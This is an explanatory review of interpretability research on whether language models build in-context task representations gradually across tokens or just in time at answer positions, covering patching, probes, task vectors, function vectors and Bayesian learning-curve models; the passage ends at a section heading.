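# Gradual evidence accrual or just-in-time task representations in in-context learning

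## What the two hypotheses say

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task that it infers from examples or instructions in its prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) describes the new behaviour as temporary. The model's weights do not change, so anything it learns about the task from the prompt must be held in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. Each activation belongs to a particular place in the text. One can therefore ask where in the text the model represents the task, and whether that representation develops gradually or forms only when the model has to answer.

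A prompt can present the task of giving a word's opposite as a series of questions and answers: "Q: true A: false Q: open A: closed Q: tall A: short Q: early A:". This prompt has three demonstrations, or worked input-output pairs, so it is a three-shot prompt (a k-shot prompt has k demonstrations). It contains no instruction, so the model has to work out from the pairs that the next word should be "late".

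A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and each token position has its own activations. The letters "Q" and "A", the colons and the line breaks between questions and answers are format tokens, which would be the same in a prompt about countries and their capitals. The words "false", "closed" and "short" are label tokens, the outputs of the demonstrations. The final colon is the pre-answer token, the last token before the model must produce an answer. The three earlier colons after "A" have the same role, because a language model predicts the next token at every position, even where the prompt already supplies it. The model therefore predicts an answer four times, after zero, one, two and three complete demonstrations.

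### How a transformer reads the prompt

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives what has become the standard description of them. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, and each layer in turn reads from this vector and adds its result to it. A layer has a feedforward part, which works on every position separately, and an attention part, which is the only one that moves information between positions. At each position i, an attention head adds a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones to the residual stream. The mix is the sum over j of A(i, j) · v(j), where v(j) is a linear function of the residual stream at position j and the weight A(i, j) is zero for every j later than i.

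Because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, its activations depend only on the text up to that point. Adding a fourth demonstration to the antonym prompt therefore leaves every activation in the first three unchanged. This allows software to store the vectors that attention needs from past tokens and process only the new token at each step of generation, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains. When researchers write that a task representation "fades" or "switches off" along the prompt, they are comparing one position with another. A representation at the second "A:" remains available to later tokens even when the model does not rebuild it at the next "Q".

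A recurrent network, the older design for sequences, has no such store. It computes a hidden state h(t) = f(x(t), h(t − 1)) from the current token x(t) and the previous state. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) compares this scheme with the transformer's. If the state after "short" has lost the evidence about opposites, no later step can recover it, so a recurrent network must carry a summary forward. A transformer can also carry a summary forward, in the activations of later tokens, or it can go back to the demonstrations when it has to produce an answer.

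Both routes can yield the same answer. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities from evidence. In the notation of the antonym prompt, the probability of a task given n demonstrations is proportional to P(demonstration n | task) × P(task | the first n − 1 demonstrations). This corresponds to keeping a running belief and updating it after each demonstration. The same probability is also proportional to P(task) multiplied by the likelihoods of all n demonstrations, which can be gathered in a single pass at the end. Because the two calculations give the same result, we can't tell from the answers alone which one took place.

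A transformer also has a limit that a recurrent network does not. An attention head in the tenth layer reads what the first nine layers computed at earlier positions, and only later layers can read its output. Information can move from position to position at most as many times as the model has layers, which is 42 in Gemma-2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google. A 32-shot antonym prompt is a couple of hundred tokens long, so a model of that depth cannot update one state token by token through the whole prompt. If its task representation grows at every token, each token has to draw on many earlier positions at once.

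Some recent models combine recurrence and attention. In Qwen3.8-27B, three of every four layers replace attention over earlier positions with a recurrent state (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Same Answer, Different Future*, 2026). Such a hybrid can both carry information forward in its state and re-read earlier positions. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) describes an experiment in which a hybrid model processed a neutral company filing with the recurrent state from a different, informative one. This reproduced 44 percent of the informative filing's influence on the output, and attention accounted for a similar share. Findings about attention-only transformers may therefore not apply to these models.

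### The hypotheses, and two senses of "gradual"

Under the gradual-accrual hypothesis, evidence builds up across tokens as the model reads the context, and the task representation becomes steadily more stable and robust. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) call this the simple and intuitive picture in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a Google DeepMind study. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, a usable task representation appears only at the few tokens where it is needed, mainly pre-answer tokens. Between those tokens, the activations may still differ from one task to another, but they could not make the model perform the task.

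A task representation is usually considered usable, or transferable, if copying its activations into a prompt without demonstrations makes the model perform the task. S(t) denotes how well the activations at position t pass this test. Under gradual accrual, S(t) rises, or at least does not fall, as t increases. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, S(t) is close to zero almost everywhere and high at the positions where an answer is due.

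Much of the apparent conflict between findings comes from the word "gradual", which can describe improvement across demonstrations or across tokens. Improvement across demonstrations compares tokens of the same kind, such as the colons after the third and fourth "A". Improvement across tokens compares each token with the one before it, whatever its kind. A model can show one without the other, as these invented values of S(t) for the antonym prompt illustrate.

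| Token, in reading order | Model that improves at every token | Model that assembles the task when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Colon after the 1st "A" | 0 | 0 |
| "false" | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2nd "Q" | 0.30 | 0 |
| Colon after the 2nd "A" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "closed" | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3rd "Q" | 0.55 | 0 |
| Colon after the 3rd "A" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "short" | 0.65 | 0 |
| 4th "Q" | 0.70 | 0 |
| Colon after the 4th "A" | 0.75 | 0.75 |

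The columns are identical at the four pre-answer colons, so measuring only there would show smooth growth under both hypotheses. Evidence that "the representation improves with more examples" is therefore not evidence against the just-in-time hypothesis, although people often take it that way. The hypotheses differ in the rows between the colons. Li and colleagues at DeepMind found something close to the right-hand column for most of their simple tasks.

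A transformer doesn't need a task representation to predict the token after the fourth "Q", which is a colon whatever the task. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways that information useful for later predictions can still end up at an earlier position. In pre-caching, the model computes features that are irrelevant to the immediate prediction but useful later. It learns to do this because training adjusts the computation at earlier positions to reduce the error at later positions that draw on them. Under the alternative explanation, breadcrumbs, the features that help with the immediate prediction also happen to help with later ones.

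Wu and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task that is very hard without pre-caching, once normally and once without the learning signal from later positions to earlier ones. Even when a position needed the stored values only 1% of the time, the normally trained model reached a normalised error of 0.096. The other model stayed at 1.10, not far below the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. Transformers can evidently learn to prepare for later tokens. On natural text, however, Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in a small GPT-2-type model and more in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2, pre-cached features contribute less to predicting tokens further ahead than do features that directly help predict the next token.

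In the antonym prompt, a full representation of the antonym rule at every "Q" would be pre-caching. Breadcrumbs would leave something weaker, mostly at other tokens. At the colon after "Q", the model has to predict a query word, which is easier if it has registered that the queries so far were adjectives. We should therefore expect some trace of the task at such tokens even if the just-in-time hypothesis is right.

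### Probes and patching

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Here, they collect activations at one format token from many prompts for many tasks, train a simple classifier to name the task, and test it on activations it has not seen. If it succeeds, the activations contain a task identity representation, meaning that one can tell from them which task the prompt shows. Failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A probe can also succeed without detecting the rule that links inputs to outputs. For example, it can tell the antonym prompt from one about capitals using only some trace of adjectives or country names.

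Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another run, to test what the replaced activations cause. Suppose a researcher runs the three-shot antonym prompt and records the residual stream at the final colon in some middle layer, then runs the bare prompt "Q: early A:" and overwrites the residual stream at its last colon with the recorded vector. The bare prompt gives the model no reason to answer with an opposite. If the patched model answers "late", and also gives the opposites of many other words, the vector is a transferable task representation. Restored accuracy is the model's accuracy on such prompts after patching. Li and colleagues at DeepMind take the vector from a prompt that ends in a different query word, so that it cannot simply contain the answer.

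This experiment tests whether the patched activations are sufficient for the behaviour. The reverse experiment, which puts activations from an uninformative prompt into a working one, tests whether the activations it replaces are necessary, and the results can differ sharply. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace". The necessity test identifies both word embeddings, an early attention head and a later neuron, but the sufficiency test identifies only the neuron, because it combines the information from the earlier components. Restored accuracy measures sufficiency, so it can be high at a pre-answer token where all the necessary information has been combined, and zero at earlier tokens that each contain a necessary part of it.

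Patching at a single token can also miss a representation spread over many tokens. Tsvilodub and colleagues studied existing models that recommend flights after inferring a user's preferences, and tried to change the inferred preference by patching. Editing one position at one layer had no effect. When they edited eight layers at half strength across 4 tokens, the model switched to the right new recommendation in 24 percent of the test cases that called for a switch. Across 32 tokens, it did so in 82 percent. A restored accuracy of zero at the third "Q" would therefore show that the vector at that position is not enough by itself, but the vector could still contribute.

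Patching can also produce false positives, at least when a researcher patches only some directions of an activation vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such a patch can combine a direction that differs between the two prompts but has no effect with an unrelated direction that affects the output but does not normally carry the difference. The patch then changes the output as the researcher hoped, but through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

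### Why decodable information need not be used

The two methods can give different results for the same activations. This difference is central here because, under the just-in-time hypothesis, a model may contain decodable information about the task all along. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "deployable" in a context if it helps cause the response, and "inert" if it can be decoded but the model does not use it there.

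Networks pick up properties incidentally. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained networks on data in which a linguistic property was pure noise with respect to the task, and probes could still read the property well above chance. A model may also encode a relevant property but have a better route to the answer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) shows this in two-layer transformers trained to close nested brackets in the right order, a task whose correct procedure is known in advance. Probes recovered the nesting depth (a correlation of 0.67 with the true value on the harder versions of the task), yet removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. The models instead looked up the matching opener. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to that opener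 lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014.

Further interventions on the vectors that steer attention indicated that the depth and distance information helps determine where the models attend. So the finding that this information isn't necessary when removed from the residual stream doesn't show that it is unused. The models are also very small, and the task favors this kind of lookup.

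Finally, information can remain readable after the model has used it because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever a layer adds to the residual stream persists unless another layer removes it. In the flight models, patching changed recommendations most in the middle layers, where the preference first became decodable. Probes could still decode the preference in the upper layers, but patching there no longer had any effect, presumably because the model had already used it. The same information can thus be decodable at two depths of a single position while the output depends on it at only one. The reverse also occurs. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that changed the answer when patched, although probes recovered little of the count from them.

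### What each hypothesis predicts

| Measurement | Gradual accrual | Just in time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers as demonstrations accumulate | Rises | Rises |
| Probe for task identity at successive tokens | Rises through the prompt | No firm prediction; may be high everywhere |
| Restored accuracy at successive tokens | Rises, including at "Q" and line breaks | Near zero except at pre-answer tokens, where it may rise with each demonstration |
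| Answers after hiding early demonstrations from later tokens | Little loss, if later tokens use what has accumulated | Large loss, if the pre-answer token re-reads the demonstrations |

Learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of demonstrations, cannot distinguish the two hypotheses because they reflect only what happens at pre-answer tokens, where the hypotheses do not differ. In Bayesian models, each informative demonstration adds evidence for the right task (the setting of *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026)). These models explain the shape of a learning curve equally well whether the language model keeps a running total of this evidence or computes it at the end.

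Probes are a little more informative, but only as evidence against gradual accrual. If task identity were unreadable between answers, that would be strong evidence against it. If task identity is readable everywhere, that is consistent with both hypotheses, and a probe that is almost perfect after one demonstration cannot show further growth. Even a signal that builds up may not influence the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes models that count items in a list and have a running count readable at successive items. Editing that count changed the answer in half of the models tested; in the other half, the evidence remained correlational.

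The two hypotheses differ most sharply in what they predict for patching at successive tokens. On the gradual account, a vector from the fourth "Q", which follows three demonstrations, should restore the task better than a vector from the colon after the second "A", which follows only one. The just-in-time account predicts the opposite. A clear result either way would be considerable evidence, though less so if no single token contains the whole task representation.

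Hiding early demonstrations tests where the model gets the information for its answer, but what the test shows depends on when the mask is applied. If "true, false" and "open, closed" are hidden from the start, any hypothesis predicts a worse answer. A more informative test lets the model process "tall, short" with the first two pairs in view, and only then stops all later positions from attending to those pairs. If the answer doesn't get worse, the third demonstration must have absorbed the information needed from the first two. If it gets as bad as it would be without those pairs, the model was still relying on them directly. A partial loss is harder to interpret, because a representation that forms only at the final colon can still draw on a summary that an earlier label token has already gathered.

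## How answers change as examples are added

The main behavioural evidence for gradual accrual is that a model tends to give more probability to answers that fit the task as the number of demonstrations in the prompt increases. In several experiments, this increase closely follows a formula for adding up evidence, so it is natural to suppose that something inside the model also grows with each example.

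### In-context learning as inference about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, traced in-context learning to the coherence of the text that models learn from. A document usually keeps to one topic or style for many sentences, so a model that continues documents well has to infer such hidden properties from what it has read so far. A prompt made of demonstrations also has a hidden property, which is the task. On this account the model infers the task much as it would infer a document's topic, and its prediction is an average over possible tasks:

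P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | query, task) × P(task | demonstrations)

Without demonstrations, the query "early" is compatible with many tasks, such as giving a synonym or a translation, and the antonym task has only a small share of the probability. The pair "true, false" makes most of the alternatives unlikely, and adding "open, closed" makes most of the remaining ones unlikely too. The probability of the answer "late" therefore rises with each pair.

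Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training models on a small synthetic dataset with this kind of hidden structure. Both transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, could then learn in context. Only the LSTMs had to carry a running summary, which suggests that behaviour is weak evidence about the mechanism. Performance also depended on the order of the examples, which would not affect an exact Bayesian calculation over independent examples.

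In 2024, two papers, Agarwal and colleagues' *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* and Anil and colleagues' *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, examined prompts with dozens to hundreds of demonstrations, a range in which performance can continue to improve. Anil and colleagues also found a regular shape in the improvement, which Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, later built into a model of how beliefs change. The loss on the nth demonstration, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its label, falls roughly as a power law:

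L(n) = L(∞) + A/n^α

Here L(∞) is the level where the loss eventually settles, A is the initial excess over that level, and α determines how fast the excess shrinks. If α is 0.5, the model needs four times as many demonstrations to halve the excess.

### The belief-dynamics model

In this literature, a model's "belief" in a hypothesis is just the probability that its outputs imply. Bigelow and colleagues consider two hypotheses: c, that the model should answer in some target way, for example as a person with psychopathic traits would, and c′, that it should not. Bayes' rule is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two hypotheses. For a prompt x,

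log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)].

The first term on the right, b, is the log-odds before the model has read any demonstrations. It is negative if the model normally avoids the target behaviour. The second term is the evidence that the demonstrations provide. The probability of several independent demonstrations is a product, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so each demonstration adds its own contribution.

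To work out the size of the contributions, Bigelow and colleagues assume that every label that conflicts with a hypothesis lowers the logarithm of its likelihood by the same amount. In their prompts all labels agree with c and conflict with c′. N demonstrations should therefore provide evidence in proportion to N. Real models learn more slowly than this, so Bigelow and colleagues let the nth demonstration contribute A/n^α, as in the power law. For α below 1, the contributions add up to approximately

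A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [A/(1 − α)] × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α).

This gives the formula for the learning curve:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α), and probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

Only the additive form comes from Bayes' rule. Treating the demonstrations as independent would give the hundredth as much weight as the first (α = 0). The discount on later evidence is an empirical correction, and the formula does not explain why later demonstrations carry less weight.

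Suppose that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the evidence equals the square root of N.

| Demonstrations (N) | Evidence (√N) | Log-odds | Probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 6 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 0.98 |

Each row adds the same amount of evidence, but the probability rises by 0.10 in the first and last steps and by 0.38 in each of the two middle steps. The change is even sharper if an experimenter scores only the model's preferred answer, because with these values the model would be wrong with 15 demonstrations and right with 17. A sudden jump in accuracy is therefore compatible with evidence that has grown steadily since the first demonstration.

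How sudden the change looks also depends on the scale of the graph's horizontal axis. On a logarithmic scale, most of the increase in probability falls in the short stretch between 4 and 36 demonstrations. On a linear scale, the same curve rises fairly gently, and no single demonstration raises the probability by more than about 3.4 percentage points.

### How well the formula predicts behaviour

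Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on questions about personality. Each question asks whether a statement is something the model would say, and either "yes" or "no" is the answer that matches a target persona. Five sets of 1,000 questions cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. "Yes" matches the persona in half of the questions, so a model cannot succeed by learning to say yes. For each of 25 values of N between 0 and 128, they drew 100 random sequences of N demonstrations and measured the probability of the matching answer to a further question. They used Llama-3.1-8B for the main experiments and repeated them with Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

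They also changed the models' initial inclination by activation steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream. To obtain the vector, they took the average activations at the final token for two contrasting sets of examples and subtracted one from the other. They then added it, multiplied by a strength m, at the one layer where it had the most effect, the twelfth in the case of Llama-3.1-8B. If steering shifts the log-odds by a constant amount whatever the demonstrations, the formula becomes

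log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α),

where a measures how sensitive the model is to the vector. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point, the number of demonstrations at which the target answer becomes the more probable one:

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the worked example, adding 1 to the log-odds through steering would lower the crossover from 16 demonstrations to 9, and subtracting 1 would raise it to 25.

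For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to average probabilities at every combination of N and steering strength. They repeatedly left out a few neighbouring strengths and predicted the probabilities there. The average correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For crossover points, the correlations were 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

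The formula also predicted behaviour well in other tests. Llama-3.1-70B needed only a few demonstrations to adopt a persona, but its behaviour still correlated with the predictions at 0.98. In another test, the demonstrations classified sentences about finance with shuffled labels, so a model had to learn, for instance, to use a different word for positive sentences. This task has three possible answers instead of two, and the model needed many more demonstrations, but the correlation was still 0.96. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the models already display readily, such as an interest in science.

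These correlations are good evidence that steering shifts the whole learning curve by a roughly constant amount in log-odds. They do not show that a curve fitted to the first 32 demonstrations would predict behaviour at 128, because the held-out data came from new steering strengths at values of N that the fit had already covered at other strengths. The persona probabilities also soon level off near 1, and any S-shaped curve with the right plateau would match those points.

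Another limitation, which Bigelow and colleagues point out, is that the formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data. The average over the 100 sequences would rise smoothly even if the model switched abruptly to the persona in each one, as long as the switch came at different points, such as after 9 demonstrations in one sequence and after 20 in another. So the fitted curves don't establish that the answers become gradually more probable within a single sequence, let alone that an internal representation grows.

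### Belief change on scientific evidence

The persona demonstrations all support the same conclusion, which is rarely true of evidence outside such experiments. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, for example that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells, together with up to 16 results from related experiments. Some results supported the hypothesis, others counted against it, and many had little bearing on it. The models had to state the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis. The questions covered the effects of drugs on gene activity, experiments that disable genes in cancer cells, and studies that link genetic variants to traits.

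Igoe and colleagues measured belief change in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. Ten decibans mean a tenfold change in the odds, and about three mean a doubling. This unit lets researchers compare models that start from different beliefs. A change from 0.50 to 0.60 and one from 0.90 to 0.93 are both a little under two decibans, although the first is about three times as large in probability. One unit of natural log-odds is 4.34 decibans, so the first 16 demonstrations in the worked example contribute about 17 decibans.

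All seven models in this part of the study gave more probability to the truth after seeing 16 results than before seeing any. The increase was statistically clear in 19 of 21 combinations of model and field. The two exceptions were the frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on the experiments that disable genes. Averaged over the fields, the evidence moved Claude Opus 5 towards the truth by 1.39 decibans, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. It moved the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without written reasoning, by 4.37 decibans, a factor of 2.7.

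Larger changes in belief were not necessarily better. Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each change in belief with the change in how often the hypothesis turned out to be true. A ratio of 1 would mean that the updates were the right size, and a lower ratio that they were too large. Qwen3 without reasoning scored 0.13, so its updates were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. The frontier models also scored below 1. Noise may explain part of the shortfall, because most of the models stated each probability only once, and random variation between their answers lowers the ratio. A model can overreact to individual results and still move little overall, because updates in opposite directions cancel.

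Igoe and colleagues also tested whether evidence adds up in log-odds, as the belief-dynamics model assumes. They paired a result that supported the hypothesis with an equal and opposite one, then compared the effect of presenting both with the sum of their separate effects. The discrepancy was 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6-Sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5, and 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning. The discrepancy for Qwen3 fell to 2.87 when it reasoned in writing first.

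In this test, the additive formula describes GPT-5.6-Sol well but describes Qwen3 poorly when it must answer immediately. This contrast somewhat limits what the test can show about internal representations. Both frontier models reasoned at length before answering, so they could weigh the results one by one in their own text. Their final probabilities may therefore reflect a tally they wrote down after reading the evidence. Qwen3's mode without reasoning, where the formula fit poorly, is closer to ordinary few-shot prompting.

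### Is the updating really Bayesian?

Several studies have compared models with an exact Bayesian calculation, usually on coin flips or other simple data for which the right answer is easy to compute. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property, which every Bayesian predictor has when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and assigns some probability to heads on the next flip. If the model then generates more flips itself, they contain no new information about the coin, so the probability of heads on later flips, averaged over many such continuations, should equal the original probability.

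With 50 observed flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range that Falck and colleagues expected of a Bayesian reference model, although GPT-4 often did not. Deviations became more frequent with 100 generated flips. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues also estimated that, as the number of observed flips grew, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 gained certainty more slowly than the Bayesian reference, which is consistent with the discount in the belief-dynamics model. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

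The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence about how models use examples. As Falck and colleagues acknowledge, even a small chance of deviating at each step becomes substantial over a long sequence. At 1 percent per step, the chance of at least one deviation is 22 percent over 25 steps and 63 percent over 100. The failures on shorter continuations are harder to explain this way.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models are not exactly Bayesian, since reordering the same examples changes their predictions. They ask how much worse this makes the predictions. Suppose the correct probability of heads is 0.5, and a model predicts 0.4 when it sees the flips in one order and 0.6 when it sees them in another. The average of the two predictions is exactly right, but each prediction alone has an error of about 0.03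 bits. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average error across orders is always the sum of the error of the averaged prediction and an extra error from relying on a single order.

In experiments by Chlon and colleagues, the total gap from Bayesian predictions was small. After 256 binary observations, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were 0.020 bits worse than the Bayesian ones, and those of the 14-billion-parameter version were 0.011 bits worse. For sequences of four different symbols, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Before scoring, the researchers mixed a 1 percent share of uniform guessing into the predictions. After 256 observations, however, a Bayesian calculation and a simple count of frequencies give nearly the same answer. Short sequences allow a more informative comparison, because a pure count gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. On these, the order-averaged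 predictions stayed within 0.2 bits of the Bayesian ones.

Other coin-flip experiments fit Bayesian updating less closely. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that all the models they tested initially favoured heads, and that examples then moved them in broadly the Bayesian direction. They also switched the coin's probability of heads from 75 to 25 percent halfway through a series of 100 flips. To reproduce the models' behaviour, they had to multiply the weight of all earlier flips by a constant factor at each new flip. The best-fitting factor was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. With these factors, all past flips together never count for more than about eight flips at full weight in the first model and two in the second.

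Such rapid forgetting seems hard to reconcile with evidence that accumulates over 128 demonstrations. Gupta and colleagues also discount the oldest observations, whereas in the belief-dynamics model the newest demonstrations count least, each adding less than the one before. The difference in the data probably explains much of this disagreement, since forgetting makes sense when a coin's bias changes, and the persona in the demonstrations never changed.

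Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on up to 100 flips of a coin with a constant bias. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50 percent, and larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100. The seven included the two sizes of Qwen2.5 that had come close to the Bayesian answer in Chlon and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments presented plain sequences of symbols, whereas *BayesBench* supplied one flip per turn of a conversation and asked a multiple-choice question. The format evidently affects how Bayesian a model appears to be.

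The models tested therefore do not perform exact Bayesian updating, and how closely they approximate it varies with the data and the format. The case for gradual accrual requires only that the log-odds of the right answer tend to grow with the number of consistent examples, and in most of these experiments they do.

### Why learning curves cannot decide between the hypotheses

All of these curves come from pre-answer tokens, where the two hypotheses make the same predictions. Bigelow and colleagues used a separate prompt for each number of demonstrations, and Igoe and colleagues ran the model separately for each number of results, from 0 to 16. The points on each curve therefore come from separate runs, 17 of them for Igoe and colleagues, and don't show one belief developing over time.

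Measuring repeatedly within a single conversation does not solve the problem. Samanta and colleagues compared predictions on the same coin flips, made either with a fresh prompt each time or in a running conversation. The predictions of smaller models differed visibly between the formats, and the difference shrank in larger models. Neither a difference nor agreement shows whether a model keeps a running tally. The predictions could differ because the conversation also contains the model's own earlier replies, and they could agree even if the model keeps a tally, since it may build up the same one whenever it reads the same flips.

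The formula itself is compatible with both hypotheses. In a running tally, the model adds an ever smaller amount after each demonstration:

total after N = total after (N − 1) + γ[N^(1−α) − (N − 1)^(1−α)]

In the worked example, the first demonstration adds 1, the second 0.41, the third 0.32 and the sixteenth 0.13, for a total of 4. Alternatively, the model may store no total. Instead, when it has to answer, it processes all N demonstrations and gives each the same weight, γN^(−α). With 16 demonstrations the weight is 0.25, and the total is again 4. The two procedures give the same total for every N, so they predict the same learning curve, crossover points and correlation with held-out data. A single attention head at the pre-answer token could carry out the second procedure.

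The procedures would give different results if the examples conflicted. The running tally described here favours early examples, while equal weighting makes their order irrelevant. Igoe and colleagues tested the effect of order by moving one strong piece of evidence to different positions among neutral ones. Placing it first increased its effect by 0.69 decibans in Qwen3 without reasoning, reduced it by 0.27 in Claude Opus 5, and made no clear difference in GPT-5.6-Sol. Even a consistent pattern would show only how much each example matters to the answer, not when the model takes it into account. A model that re-reads its examples can attend more to some positions than to others, and a running tally can give all examples equal weight if it also keeps count of them.

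Bigelow and colleagues made one measurement inside the network that bears on growth across demonstrations. They computed steering vectors from prompts with increasing numbers of demonstrations. The vectors became much longer after the first demonstration, then grew slowly in most layers. This growth would be expected if the task representation strengthens with more examples. But the vectors come from activations at the final token of each prompt, where both hypotheses allow it.

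## Which tokens hold a usable task representation

To compare the two hypotheses at tokens other than the pre-answer tokens, researchers have to test whether a token's activations could make a model perform the task. Two groups published methods for doing this in October 2023, and Li and colleagues at DeepMind later applied both to one token after another in the same prompt.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model handles a few-shot prompt in two steps. It compresses the demonstrations S into a vector θ(S), then applies the rule that this vector represents to the query x:

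T([S, x]) = f(x; θ(S))

Here T is the whole transformer, and f is the same transformer run without demonstrations but with the vector inserted. If this is right, a vector taken from one run of the model can be used in another.

Their test works like the earlier patching experiment on the antonym prompt. The few-shot prompt ends in a dummy query, such as "heavy", and the task vector is the residual stream at the prompt's final colon after some layer L. This vector replaces the residual stream at the same layer and at the final colon of a second prompt, which contains only the real query, such as "early". In the second run, the later layers have no demonstrations to attend to, but they can still attend to "early" and apply the rule to it.

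Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They tried different values of L, and a layer near or somewhat before the middle usually worked best. With the best layer, the procedure kept about 80 to 90 percent of the models' accuracy with real demonstrations. Without the vector, the models reached only 10 to 20 percent.

When the inserted vector and the demonstrations specified different tasks, the model usually followed the vector. In one test, the demonstrations turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, but the vector came from a prompt that turned them into "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time. In two similar conflicts, between the first and last items of a list and between two operations on letters, it followed the vector 78 and 77 percent of the time. The later layers could still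 attend to the demonstrations in these runs, but they mostly relied on the vector at the final token.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. For each head, they first computed its average output at the final token over many prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, such as "Q: true A: short Q: open A: false", which no longer show a consistent rule. In these runs they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured the effect:

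effect of the head = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

They averaged this effect over tasks and selected the heads with the largest values, 10 of the 448 heads in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. A task's function vector is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on that task. The researchers added it to the residual stream at the final token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

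When prompts contained no demonstrations, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures cover only queries that the models answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so 100 percent would mean fully recovering that performance. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase of the form "The word 'x', means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x in 1.5 percent of cases without the antonym vector and in 55 percent with it.

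Task vectors and function vectors can fail for different reasons. A task vector overwrites everything at its token, including anything the model has already computed there about the new prompt. A function vector preserves that information but must be strong enough to influence later layers.

Neither method requires the vector to be human-readable. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often point towards the words that a task uses as answers, but a vector rebuilt from that information alone did not reproduce the full effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a sharper contrast in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. When the task was to give a word's first letter, the function vector scored 1.00, while the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate activations, scored 0.08.

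### Testing one token after another

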